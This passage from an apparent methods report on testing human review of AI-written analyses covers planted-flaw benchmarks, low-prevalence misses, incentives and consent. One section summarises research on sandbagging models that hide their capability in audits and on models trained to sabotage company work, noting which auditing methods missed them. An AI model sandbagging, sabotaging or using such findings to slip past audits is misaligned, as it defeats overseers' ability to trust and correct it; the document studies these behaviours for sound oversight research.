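catch rate = v × (catch rate for tool-visible flaws) + (1 − v) × (catch rate for tool-silent flaws)

Suppose teams catch 90% of tool-visible flaws and 30% of tool-silent ones, while lone reviewers catch 85% and 10%. Their overall scores depend heavily on the mix:

| Flaws in the study | Lone reviewers | Teams | Difference |
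|---|---|---|---|
| 80% tool-visible | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| 20% tool-visible | 25% | 42% | 17 points |

The reviewers are equally good in both rows. Neither mix would support the short-session objection at the 20-percentage-point threshold suggested earlier, although the teams do reach that threshold on tool-silent flaws alone (30% against 10%). Researchers should therefore report the catch rate for each class, so that readers can put their own institution's mix into the formula. If a company runs the tools first and returns everything they flag to the author, its reviewers will see almost only tool-silent flaws, and 30% will be a much better forecast of their catch rate than 78%.

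In practice, catch rates can differ this much between kinds of flaw. Sii's *AI Testing Lab Study, part two* describes a test in which 16 participants used AI tools to look for 19 planted defects in a loan application system. A typical participant found about six. Thirteen of the 16 found a wrong status code, two noticed that an old session stayed active after a password change, and nobody found either of two defects in how the system approved loans. The average catch rate of about a third doesn't describe any of these defects well. Sii, an IT company that sells testing services, graded the defects by its own view of their difficulty instead of running tools on them, so its classes only roughly match the two used here.

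### Do planted bugs behave like real ones?

Security researchers have argued for years about planted flaws, which they use to test *fuzzers*, programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. Real bugs with a known cause are scarce, so in 2016 researchers introduced LAVA, which adds bugs to existing programs automatically. It finds parts of the input that hardly affect what the program does, then adds code that causes a memory error when those parts contain a particular value. *Chaff Bugs* (2018) points out that every such bug comes with an input that triggers it, so anyone can check that the bug is there.

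LAVA's critics doubt that its bugs resemble the ones programmers make, and *Evaluating Manual Intervention to Address the Challenges of Bug Finding with KLEE* (2018) says there is no guarantee that they do. The most thorough test of this came from Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, a group that included some of LAVA's creators. For *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), they ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using over 80 years of processor time. Sixteen of the programs came from a bug-finding competition that mostly used newer versions of LAVA. In those 16, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs. The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

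That comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the real bugs show up reliably only with a memory checker, which was switched off. All 17 known bugs in one program needed different start-up options from the ones the researchers used. The best evidence comes from a program that identifies file types, where two of the four known bugs needed no memory checker. The fuzzers reached all but 13 of the 1,831 blocks of code involved in the four bugs but triggered none of the bugs. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four.

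Bundt and colleagues think location explains much of the gap. LAVA puts bugs along a path that a known input already takes through the program. In the three programs where they compared locations, about 85% of the planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The real bugs tended to be further away, partly because years of testing had already removed the easy ones. Unchecked AI outputs will still contain easy flaws, so planted flaws may be more like the flaws in those outputs than like the bugs left in heavily tested software.

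The study also shows that a single setting can greatly change how many bugs a tool finds. In its basic form, AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs. It found 655 when the researchers gave it a list of constants from the program, which often included the value that triggered the bug. The list therefore changed most of the planted bugs from tool-silent to tool-visible.

Bundt and colleagues conclude that planted bugs are easier to find than real ones but still useful for comparing fuzzers. Their experiment couldn't test whether the fuzzers that do best on planted bugs also do best on real bugs, because every fuzzer scored zero on the real ones. Similarly, a review study's catch rate for planted flaws will probably be too high for natural flaws, but the difference between lone reviewers and teams may still be about right. However, extra hours might help more with one kind of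 flaw than the other, which the example study could check by using some of each.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the largest recent test with planted flaws, the AI Cyber Challenge, teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws without human help. The US defence research agency DARPA organised the competition with a health research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the August 2025 final in *SoK*. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source software to which the organisers had added vulnerabilities. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

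The systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities, but published percentages differ. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney gave 54 out of 70, or 77%. The current version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86%. According to an editor's note, the administrator reviewed the number of planted vulnerabilities and reduced it from 70 to 63, but the note gives no reason for the change. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, after leaving out five projects that the organisers did not score. The other seven vulnerabilities may have been in those projects.

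The systems' score rose nine percentage points even though they found nothing more. The same article reports that they repaired 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but they repaired 43, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. Researchers can avoid this confusion by preregistering the list of planted flaws and the acceptable reasons for dropping one later.

The 86% also pools the results of all seven systems, as if they were a nominal team, and it mixes easy and hard vulnerabilities. To see which were which, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer three times, for up to six hours each, on the parts of the software that contained planted vulnerabilities. It found 34 of the 63. Some were easy on purpose, because the organisers wanted them to test repair, not detection. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer had missed. Combined with DARPA's total of 54, this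 gives a catch rate for each class:

| Class | Planted | Found by at least one system |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-visible (the fuzzer found it) | 34 | 32 (94%) |
| Tool-silent (the fuzzer missed it) | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| All | 63 | 54 (86%) |

Neither source gives the split, and it is right only if both counted the same 54. If so, the systems would have scored about 90% on a set where tools could find 80% of the flaws, and 80% on a set where tools could find 20%. The 76% is a better measure of what the systems added to existing tools than the headline figure. The programming language mattered too, since the fuzzer found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java.

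Better systems may also not account for the whole improvement since the previous year's semifinal. Carney reports that the systems found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities there, or 37%. The semifinal used different vulnerabilities, and if a smaller share of them were tool-visible, that difference explains part of the rise.

The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The total number of unplanted vulnerabilities is unknown, so a catch rate can't be calculated from these counts, but they show that a package can have flaws even if nobody planted any. The ten "sound" analyses in the example study therefore still need the expert checks described earlier.

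### Sorting the candidates

The researchers should settle which tools the reviewers will use, with what settings and time limits, before anyone plants a flaw. AFL's results show that "run as usual" is too vague without these details.

The planters then write more flaws than the study needs, perhaps 30 for the ten places in the example study, without seeing the tools' results. If they could test and revise each flaw, they would end up writing flaws for the tools to catch or to miss. Once all the flaws are written, someone else runs the tools on them and sorts them.

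The researchers should also run the kit on the original, sound version of each analysis. If a tool gives the same warning for both versions, it hasn't detected the flaw. A tool's report should meet the same standard as a reviewer's. Some software prints 200 warnings for a single file, which is little help to a reviewer who has to read them all to find the right one. The researchers could count only the first ten warnings, provided they choose the limit in advance.

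Flaws are harder to classify when the tool is an AI assistant, because its answers vary between runs. Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of flagging a particular flaw each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as tool-visible if their fuzzer found it at least once in three runs. Under that rule, this flaw has a 66% chance of being classified as tool-visible. If the rule required two successes, the chance would be 22%. It would be better to run the assistant ten times on each flaw and call the flaw tool-visible after at least eight successes and tool-silent after at most two. The flaws in between can form a third class.

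If only some participants have the assistant, each flaw needs two labels, one for the ordinary tools alone and one for those tools plus the assistant. For example, if the assistant reliably points out the missing patients, that flaw is tool-visible for participants who have the assistant and tool-silent for the rest. Comparisons between the two groups should use the same label for a given flaw so that both groups are scored on the same set of flaws.

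If ten of the 20 analyses are flawed, an even split of five tool-visible and five tool-silent flaws lets the researchers measure the catch rate for each class reasonably well. They can then estimate a realistic mix by running the same kit on natural flaws. If the kit flags eight of 20 natural flaws, the estimated share of tool-visible flaws is 40%, and the teams that catch 90% of tool-visible flaws and 30% of tool-silent ones would catch 54% overall. The plan should give this calculation and the source of the natural flaws.

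The 40% figure will be too high if people found many of those natural flaws by running tools, and too low if the flaws come from a company that had already run its tools and fixed whatever they flagged. The researchers should therefore report the overall catch rate for a range of mixes. For these teams, for example, it would be 42% if 20% of flaws were tool-visible and 66% if 60% were.

### Writing and checking the flaws

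The people who plant the flaws should have no contact with the reviewers and should not score their reports. A planter who answers a reviewer's question about the data may accidentally hint at a flaw, and one who scores reports may give too much credit to a vague remark about the right line of code. A third person can pass on questions and check that the answers don't hint at the flaws.

It also helps to have several planters, since each will favour certain kinds of mistake. One of them can be an AI model, but not the model that assists the reviewers, because the planter and the assistant would then have the same blind spots. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) raises a similar objection to EvilCoder, a program that uses static analysis to decide where to insert a bug. The limits of that analysis also limit the bugs, so they may bias a test of other static analysis tools.

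Every planted flaw needs proof that it is real. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the proof was an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. For a data analysis, the researchers can run the original and altered versions and compare the results. If the treatment lowers blood pressure by 1 point in the original and by 6 in the altered version, and a doctor would prescribe it only in the second case, the error counts as a flaw. A change from 6.0 to 5.8 would be too small to count. Two experts who did not write the flaw should confirm the judgement.

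A study that skips this step can blame reviewers for missing flaws that nobody could have found. Of the 150 bugs that the fuzzers missed in the 16 competition programs, 96 were in a single image decoder. LAVA added those 96 using a method that supplies no input to trigger them, and Bundt and colleagues warn that such bugs may be impossible to trigger.

Reviewers also need to know what counts as proof. One vulnerability in the AI Cyber Challenge caused a crash only the second time the program ran. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran the input only once and discarded a correct finding. A team in the example study might similarly drop a real objection because it thinks it must fix the analysis before reporting the error.

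Reviewers can recognize planted flaws by their style. Bundt and colleagues mention obviously machine-generated variable names and code that doesn't fit the rest of the program. The date a file was last modified can also be a clue, so the planters should edit and save the sound analyses too, making changes that don't affect the results.

The researchers can then show experts ten planted and ten natural flaws, tell them where each one is, and ask which are planted. Three experts would give 60 judgements, and guessing would get about 30 right. If 45 are right, the planted flaws are recognisable and need more work. If 32 are right, the experts probably can't tell planted flaws from natural ones very well, though with so few judgements their true accuracy could be from about 41% to 66%. The actual range is wider, because three judgements of the same flaw are not independent.

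A planted flaw can look natural and still be easier to find than a natural one. LAVA's bugs were easy to find mainly because of where they were, and better variable names would not have changed that. The researchers should record whether each flaw is in the main analysis or in a file that reviewers seldom open, and compare the locations of planted and natural flaws. They should also compare the catch rates for planted and natural flaws within each class. If teams catch 60% of the planted tool-silent flaws but only 35% of the natural ones, the lower figure is the better guide to real work.

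### Harmless oddities and the auditing game

A reviewer who knows that someone has tampered with half the analyses may object to anything unusual. To keep this strategy from working, the researchers can add harmless oddities to both sound and flawed analyses. For example, the code might convert every weight from kilograms to pounds and back again, which doesn't change the result. Anyone who reports this as an error has raised a false alarm. The oddities should be about as common as in ordinary AI-written analyses, because too many would push the false alarm rate above what any institution would see.

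The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used harmless oddities in an experiment on *sandbagging*, which is when a model conceals how capable it is during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team of three to four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. A second team of three to four then had to work out which models sandbagged, without knowing how the first team had made them.

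Two of the three harmless models had strange habits that did not lower their test scores, such as switching languages while reasoning. One of the sandbagging models also had a strange habit, so a strange habit alone did not show whether a model was sandbagging. A referee enforced the rules and judged the second team's conclusions and evidence. The two teams had first played a practice game, partly to check that no information leaked between them.

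The first team also had to prove that its planted faults were real. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the team switched the fault off. A harmless model could not score more than 5 points below the model it was made from. The team left out a few combinations of model and task because it could not be sure of meeting this standard.

The second team worked on the same five models in two phases. It could use additional methods in the second phase, but it did not yet know its results from the first.

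| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Harmless models wrongly accused | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In phase two, the team caught the sandbagging model it had missed before but lost confidence in its verdict on the one it had caught. Coin tosses would get two or fewer models right half the time, so neither phase's score is clearly better or worse than guessing. The methods changed along with the hours, so the one-model improvement in the score can't be attributed to the extra time. Taylor and colleagues note that one team and a handful of models cannot provide a general detection rate.

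The team had software, expertise and up to 240 person-hours for five models, so critics could hardly call the session short. But they could reasonably object that the team's opponents had built the models to defeat it, whereas most people who write flawed reports aren't trying to defeat their reviewers.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that suggests how much that matters. The researchers gave three models a tendency to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to hide it. A single auditor examined these models and two harmless ones, using an automated auditing tool that had already produced about 2,100 test conversations. He classified all five correctly within two hours.

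The tool's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the tool-visible one. The auditor caught the two tool-silent saboteurs by reading some of the conversations the tool had scored worst.

The two experiments used different models, faults and methods, so they don't isolate the effect of concealment. But a team with up to 240 hours found two of five faults, while one person with two hours found all five, so the planters' aims probably mattered more than the time. Researchers should therefore state whether their planters were trying to fool the reviewers. Studies that include both deliberately hidden flaws and ordinary mistakes should report the two separately, as with flaws that the reviewers' tools reveal and flaws that they don't.

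### Keeping some flaws in reserve

Planted flaws become less useful as tools improve. *EvilCoder* (2020) mentions the first tests of LAVA, in which leading tools could not find all the bugs LAVA had added. LAVA-M, a set of programs with LAVA bugs, then became a standard test for fuzzers. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) cites an experiment in which techniques that followed a simple pattern found every bug in the set. Bundt and colleagues now advise against using LAVA-M at all, because modern fuzzers find its bugs too easily and consistently.

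The example study could hold back ten of its 30 candidates, with the same mix of classes as the ten it uses, and keep them unpublished. Suppose a new AI model comes out a year later, and the researchers run it and the old one on both sets:

| | Flaws used in the study | Flaws held back |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| New model | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The new model seems much better on the first set but not on the second. It may have seen the first set during training, or its developers may have tuned it on similar flaws. If it had caught nine flaws in each set, the improvement would probably be real. With only ten flaws per set, a difference of one or two could be chance.

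Held-back flaws may not make a good reserve if they come from the same source as the main set. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) notes that LAVA-M and the competition programs that followed it contain structurally similar bugs, so a trick that works on one may work on the other. At least some of the held-back flaws should come from planters who contributed nothing to the main set.

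A better tool will also make some tool-silent flaws tool-visible. The main analysis should keep the original labels, because they describe the tool the participants used. A second table can show the new labels. If the new model flags three of the five tool-silent flaws, only the reviewers' results on the other two still show what people can catch without its help, and two flaws are too few for a reliable catch rate.

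## Spreading flaws over weeks of work

In the example study, half of the analyses are flawed, and a full-time team could finish all 20 in three weeks. A reviewer in an institution may do the same job for years and seldom see a serious error. Her employer gives her more time than a short experiment does, but some kinds of extra time may lower the catch rate.

### What more time can mean

With more hours on one package, a reviewer can search more deeply, for example by rebuilding the analysis from the raw data after rereading the code. The catch-rate curve describes this kind of extra time.

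More calendar time lets a reviewer put the package down and return to it. She can ask the hospital how many patients dropped out of the trial and wait three days for the answer, or reread the code after a break. Whether a second look helps depends on why the first one failed. According to *Errors in visual search*, people's misses may be almost entirely random when targets are clearly visible, but more of their misses are systematic when targets are hard to see. By analogy, a second look should help a reviewer who overlooked the missing patients because her attention lapsed, but not one who doesn't understand the statistical method. To isolate the effect of calendar time, researchers can give one group six hours in a single day and another the same six hours spread over two weeks.

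A reviewer changes over months of doing the job. She learns which mistakes the AI system tends to make, but she may also tire of the work, and after a hundred sound analyses she may trust the next one too readily. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing automated systems wears down the skills that oversight requires. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Part of their evidence is users' own accounts, and they call some of the rest initial.

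*The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a mathematical model of skill loss. In the model, people learn only from cases where the AI fails, while their skill erodes as time passes. To keep their skill constant, they must work on this share of cases themselves:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures, and γ is how fast their skill erodes. If φ and γ are equal, people must handle 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 98% when it fails 2% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore makes it harder for people to stay in practice. The paper also considers whether people learn from checking correct outputs. If they learned as much from those as from failures, the required share would be 50% at any failure rate. Only a study lasting months could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

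### Rare flaws

*Prevalence* is the share of packages that contain a flaw. It is 50% in the example study but might be 2% in an institution with a good AI system. If people are worse at finding rare flaws, experiments where flaws are common overstate how well institutions catch them, whereas the critics complain that experiments understate it.

The best evidence that people miss rare targets more often comes from visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect among expert mammographers in a real clinic. The experts missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary work but only 12% of the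 same cancers when many of the images showed cancer, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

How often each kind of target appears also matters. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches by game players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Adding obvious coding errors to a review study might therefore do little to keep reviewers alert to a rare statistical mistake.

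Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated *sensitivity* (how well people can tell targets from other things) from the *criterion* (how much evidence people require before they report a target). When targets were rare, people required much more evidence, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest studies found the smallest shifts, a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished.

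A stricter criterion can greatly reduce the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of flaws and has a false alarm rate of 20%. After weeks of sound analyses she becomes more reluctant to object, and her false alarm rate falls to 5%. The standard signal detection model predicts that she will now catch only 29% of flaws, although she can tell flawed analyses from sound ones as well as before. A researcher who subtracted the false alarm rate from the catch rate would get 40 points before and 24 points after, and could wrongly conclude that her ability had declined. Researchers who compare different prevalences of flaws should therefore estimate sensitivity and the criterion separately.

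### Disputes over cause and remedy

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often see the target only after pressing the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
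|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, prevalence no longer had a significant effect. Participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, and someone who spends an hour on an analysis and then writes a report will rarely make this kind of slip. Some of the laboratory effect should therefore disappear in document review. But Evans and colleagues later found a large effect among mammographers, who do not view 1,400 pictures in 80 minutes, so slips are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

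In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame boredom for missed rare targets. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the displays they said whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The researchers could not assign people to daydream, so something else may have caused both the daydreaming and the misses. If boredom is the main cause, shorter shifts and more varied work might help reviewers more than extra hours on each package.

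The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including slowing responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Later experiments on searching in pairs had mixed results. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split up the search, which didn't help either.

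Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by scattering extra displays with known targets through the task. In one of their experiments, 32 students found 68% of the real targets without the extra displays and 76% with them. In another experiment, people searched for two letters, but the extra displays always contained the same one, and detection of the other letter did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the frequently planted letter, which may explain the result. Similarly, if eight of the ten planted flaws in a review study are faulty merges, the teams may learn to check merges and neglect everything else.

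Planting known targets may also be no better than adding a second person. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

In all these experiments, people searched images, usually for seconds at a time, so the results don't show how many flaws a team will miss in a six-hour review. But the effect is large enough that a review study should measure it.

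### What realistic prevalence costs

The number of packages needed to include ten flaws grows quickly as prevalence falls. The table assumes one hour per package for lone reviewers, 18 person-hours per package for teams of three, and a 40-hour week.

| Prevalence | Packages | Hours per lone reviewer | Person-hours per team | Weeks of full-time work for each team member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 360 | 3 |
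| 10% | 100 | 100 | 1,800 | 15 |
| 2% | 500 | 500 | 9,000 | 75 |

At a 2% flaw rate, the team would need almost a year and a half. Reviewing only 20 packages would not work either, because there would be a 67% chance that none of them was flawed.

A compromise prevalence of 10% would shorten the work to 15 weeks, but some participants would leave in that time. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts when the two prevalence levels were further apart, so a study at 10% would probably show part of the effect but still produce higher catch rates than one at 2%.

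Researchers could also divide the 500 packages among ten teams. Each team would review 50 packages in seven and a half weeks, and together the teams would have ten chances to catch a flaw. The reviews would still take 9,000 person-hours in total. With about one flaw per team, the researchers could not tell a good team from a lucky one, and they would learn nothing about what happens to reviewers after a year. If every team had exactly one flaw, a team that knew this could relax after finding it, so the number should vary and some teams should have none.

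Another way to save time is to make most of the sound packages one-page summaries that a team can check in ten minutes. But if only the long packages have flaws, reviewers will soon skim the short ones, so some short packages must be flawed too.

A study could instead begin with 40 sound packages and then switch to the usual mix. The first flaw would surprise the team, as it might in an institution. After two or three catches, however, the team would realise that flaws had become common, so only the first one or two flaws would test how well it finds rare ones.

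The most practical option for the example study is to measure the effect of prevalence mainly on lone reviewers, since each would need only 500 hours even at 2% prevalence. If their catch rate fell from 40% at 50% prevalence to 30% at 2%, researchers could reduce the teams' result by a quarter, assuming that low prevalence affects teams equally. That assumption could be wrong in either direction, because three colleagues may keep one another alert or may each leave the checking to the others. Researchers could test it roughly by having a few teams work at 10% prevalence.

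### Expectations and feedback

Researchers running a review study usually have to tell participants in the consent form that some packages are flawed. Someone who has found eight flaws in 16 analyses will also be suspicious of the next one. Telling participants that flaws are rare will not have the same effect as weeks of reviewing sound work. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations affect search differently depending on whether they come from experience or instructions. Researchers should ask participants every week or so what share of the packages they think are flawed. If participants answer "about a third" when only 2% are flawed, the study has not reproduced the institution's conditions, even though the packages are realistic.

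Feedback affects these expectations. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted further when people learned after every search whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably makes people even more reluctant to report anything.

Withholding feedback can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. This does not happen reliably in visual search, but reviewers also have to sort borderline cases when they decide whether an oddity counts as a flaw. A reviewer who has seen no serious error for a month may start reporting misspelt labels. Showing everyone the same definition and examples of a flaw each week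 would reduce this risk.

The earlier rule that participants don't learn their scores until the end is also realistic, because an institution may not learn about a missed flaw for months, if ever. If the institution of interest gives its reviewers monthly scores, participants in every condition should receive scores on the same schedule.

Giving each team the flaws in a different random order also helps researchers see whether performance changes over the weeks. If every team got hard flaws in the last week, their worse results could look like fatigue. One team will produce too few results to reveal a trend, so researchers have to combine results from many teams.

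Other measures can help explain a change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time per decision, disagree with the AI less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each is ambiguous on its own, since a practised reviewer also works faster. If review time falls by a third while the catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same, the reviewers have probably become more efficient. If both rates fall, they may have become more reluctant to object. If only the catch rate falls, that suggests they are searching less thoroughly.

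### The price of careful checking

Rare flaws also make it harder to pay people for careful work. Bastani and Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as AI systems make fewer errors. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon attributes this to workers reducing their effort when they realise a careful review is unlikely to find anything.

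In an invented example, checking an analysis carefully takes effort that a reviewer values at $40 and gives her a 50% chance of catching a flaw if there is one. If she doesn't check, she catches nothing. Her employer can't see how carefully she works, so it pays her for each correct final decision. If half the analyses are flawed, checking raises her chance of being right by 25 percentage points, so a payment of $160 per correct decision makes checking worthwhile. If only 2% are flawed, checking raises her chance by one point, so the payment would have to be $4,000, and a colleague who approved everything unread would collect it 98% of the time.

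Paying only for catches would be cheaper, because the careful reviewer would earn an average of $40 per analysis and the careless one nothing. But the careful reviewer would receive the $4,000 bonus only once in a hundred analyses, and a bonus that large would tempt people to raise false alarms. Somebody would also have to confirm that each reported flaw was real.

The Wharton article says a firm in this position may delay adopting the AI, use it without human review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It also suggests using AI systems that are predictably weak at certain tasks, so people know where to look for errors.

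The theory assumes that reviewers weigh their effort against their pay. Many also care about doing the job well, but according to the Wharton article, professional norms may not be enough when AI rarely fails. Money may not be enough either, since an accuracy bonus made no meaningful difference in the experiment with 2,784 participants described earlier. Researchers should therefore pay participants the way the institution they are studying pays its reviewers. If half the packages in a study are flawed and participants earn a bonus for each one they catch, they have a financial incentive to check, which salaried reviewers don't have.

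### Planted flaws in live work

Researchers can avoid the cost of hundreds of sound packages by planting flaws in work that an organisation is already reviewing. Airports have done something similar for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to introduce *threat image projection*, which randomly adds pictures of guns and other weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices. Becker and colleagues explain that screeners who spot a projected weapon learn immediately that it was a test, and that those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

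According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system also shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are so rare. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. The benefit is hard to check because the airports may have differed in other ways and the performance data are classified.

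Airports have also had problems that a review study would share. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected items look artificial, which may undermine the method. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative library of items and combining many results before judging anyone. A reviewer who caught four of ten planted flaws in a year may be no worse than a colleague who caught six.

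Mitchell and colleagues propose the same idea for AI agents. A company would plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output, and a reviewer who missed them would get a break, different work or more training. They did not test the proposal, and they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to evaluate staff. Reviewers might also start looking for canaries instead of real errors.

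These planted errors would raise prevalence, so a company that plants many of them will measure how well its staff review work with many errors. If 2% of packages have natural flaws and another 1% have planted ones, reviewers still work under nearly normal conditions. A department that reviews 1,000 packages a month would encounter about ten planted flaws in that time. The researchers would pay to write the flaws and run the study, but not for the reviews.

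### Removal and consent

A planted error in a report is more dangerous than a fake gun projected onto a baggage X-ray, because someone may copy the false figure into an email before anyone removes it. The altered version should therefore exist only inside the review software, which should block copying and forwarding. When the reviewer submits her decision, the software should replace the altered version with the original, whether or not she caught the flaw. Someone outside the review team should keep a register of planted flaws and confirm each removal the same day. If a removal fails, the study should stop until the researchers know why.

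The original then needs its own review, because the planted flaw may have distracted the first reviewer from a natural one, and she approved only the altered version. Researchers should also exclude urgent work, such as an analysis that a doctor needs for a patient that afternoon, because removing a planted flaw takes time even when nothing goes wrong.

The software can replace a false result without telling the reviewer. But she may mention the false result to a colleague, so waiting until the end of a six-month study to tell her would be risky. Telling her the same day is safer, though it makes the live study less comparable with one that gives no feedback.

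Reviewers should agree in advance that planted flaws may appear during a set period, without being told exactly when. They will probably be more careful at first, but comparing the first month with later ones would show whether this wears off. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so managers should see only group results and not learn who declined. Developers in the Lucent experiment could likewise withdraw without consequences.

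A 2021 dispute over the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, shows what can happen without consent. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed changes to the kernel's reviewers without asking them first. Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on them and wasted their time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, announced that the project would refuse further contributions from the university, and others began to recheck its earlier ones. The researchers replied that they had studied the review process, not individual people, and had kept the flawed changes out of the kernel. The university's ethics board had also decided that the work was not research on human subjects. The researchers later apologised and withdrew their paper.

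Keeping every flawed change out of the kernel would prevent harm to users, but the reviewers had still spent their time on an experiment they had not agreed to join. An ethics board's approval does not replace their agreement, particularly when the board regards the study as a test of a process. Researchers who want to study an open project with hundreds of reviewers could ask its leaders for permission and recruit volunteers to review a separate copy of the code. The volunteers would know they were in a study, so they might catch a larger share of flaws than they would in ordinary work.

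## Comparing conditions and setting the sample size

Using a published figure in place of the lone reviewers in the example study would save money, but the comparison with teams would mean little. Suppose the three-person teams catch 60% of the flaws. Participants in the coding study described earlier caught about 45%, but results in that study varied so much between tasks that slightly easier flaws in the example study could explain the whole gap.

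### Running the short condition inside the study

The short condition therefore needs the same packages and scoring rules as the long one, and it has to run at the same time. If the lone reviewers worked in spring and the teams in autumn, the researchers could not tell whether a difference in results came from the condition or from a drift like the one at Lucent, where later inspections found fewer defects.

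The participants must also come from the same pool. A lone reviewer in the example study works for 20 hours and a team member for 120, and people who volunteer to check statistics for 120 hours are probably unusual. Researchers should recruit only people who would accept either condition, then assign them at random.

### Whether a full review helps, and why

The simplest design compares the short review with the fullest one the researchers can run. It can show whether the full review catches more flaws, but not why.

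Medical researchers face the same choice when they test drugs in combination. Wolbers, Heemskerk and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments*, describe a planned trial in tuberculous meningitis that raised the dose of one drug and added another. They needed 750 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 40% to 30%. Measuring each drug's contribution would have taken at least eight times as many, or 6,000, which they considered impossible for such a rare disease. If both drugs contribute equally, each accounts for half the effect, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample. The rest of the increase allows for detecting both effects in the same trial and for unequal contributions.

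A trial with too few patients to separate the drugs can also mislead. Wolbers and colleagues estimated that if two drugs were equally effective, a trial of 1,500 patients would have about a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant effect for exactly one of them, and about a 25% chance of showing it for both. A review study that is too small could report that extra time helps and extra people don't, when both help equally.

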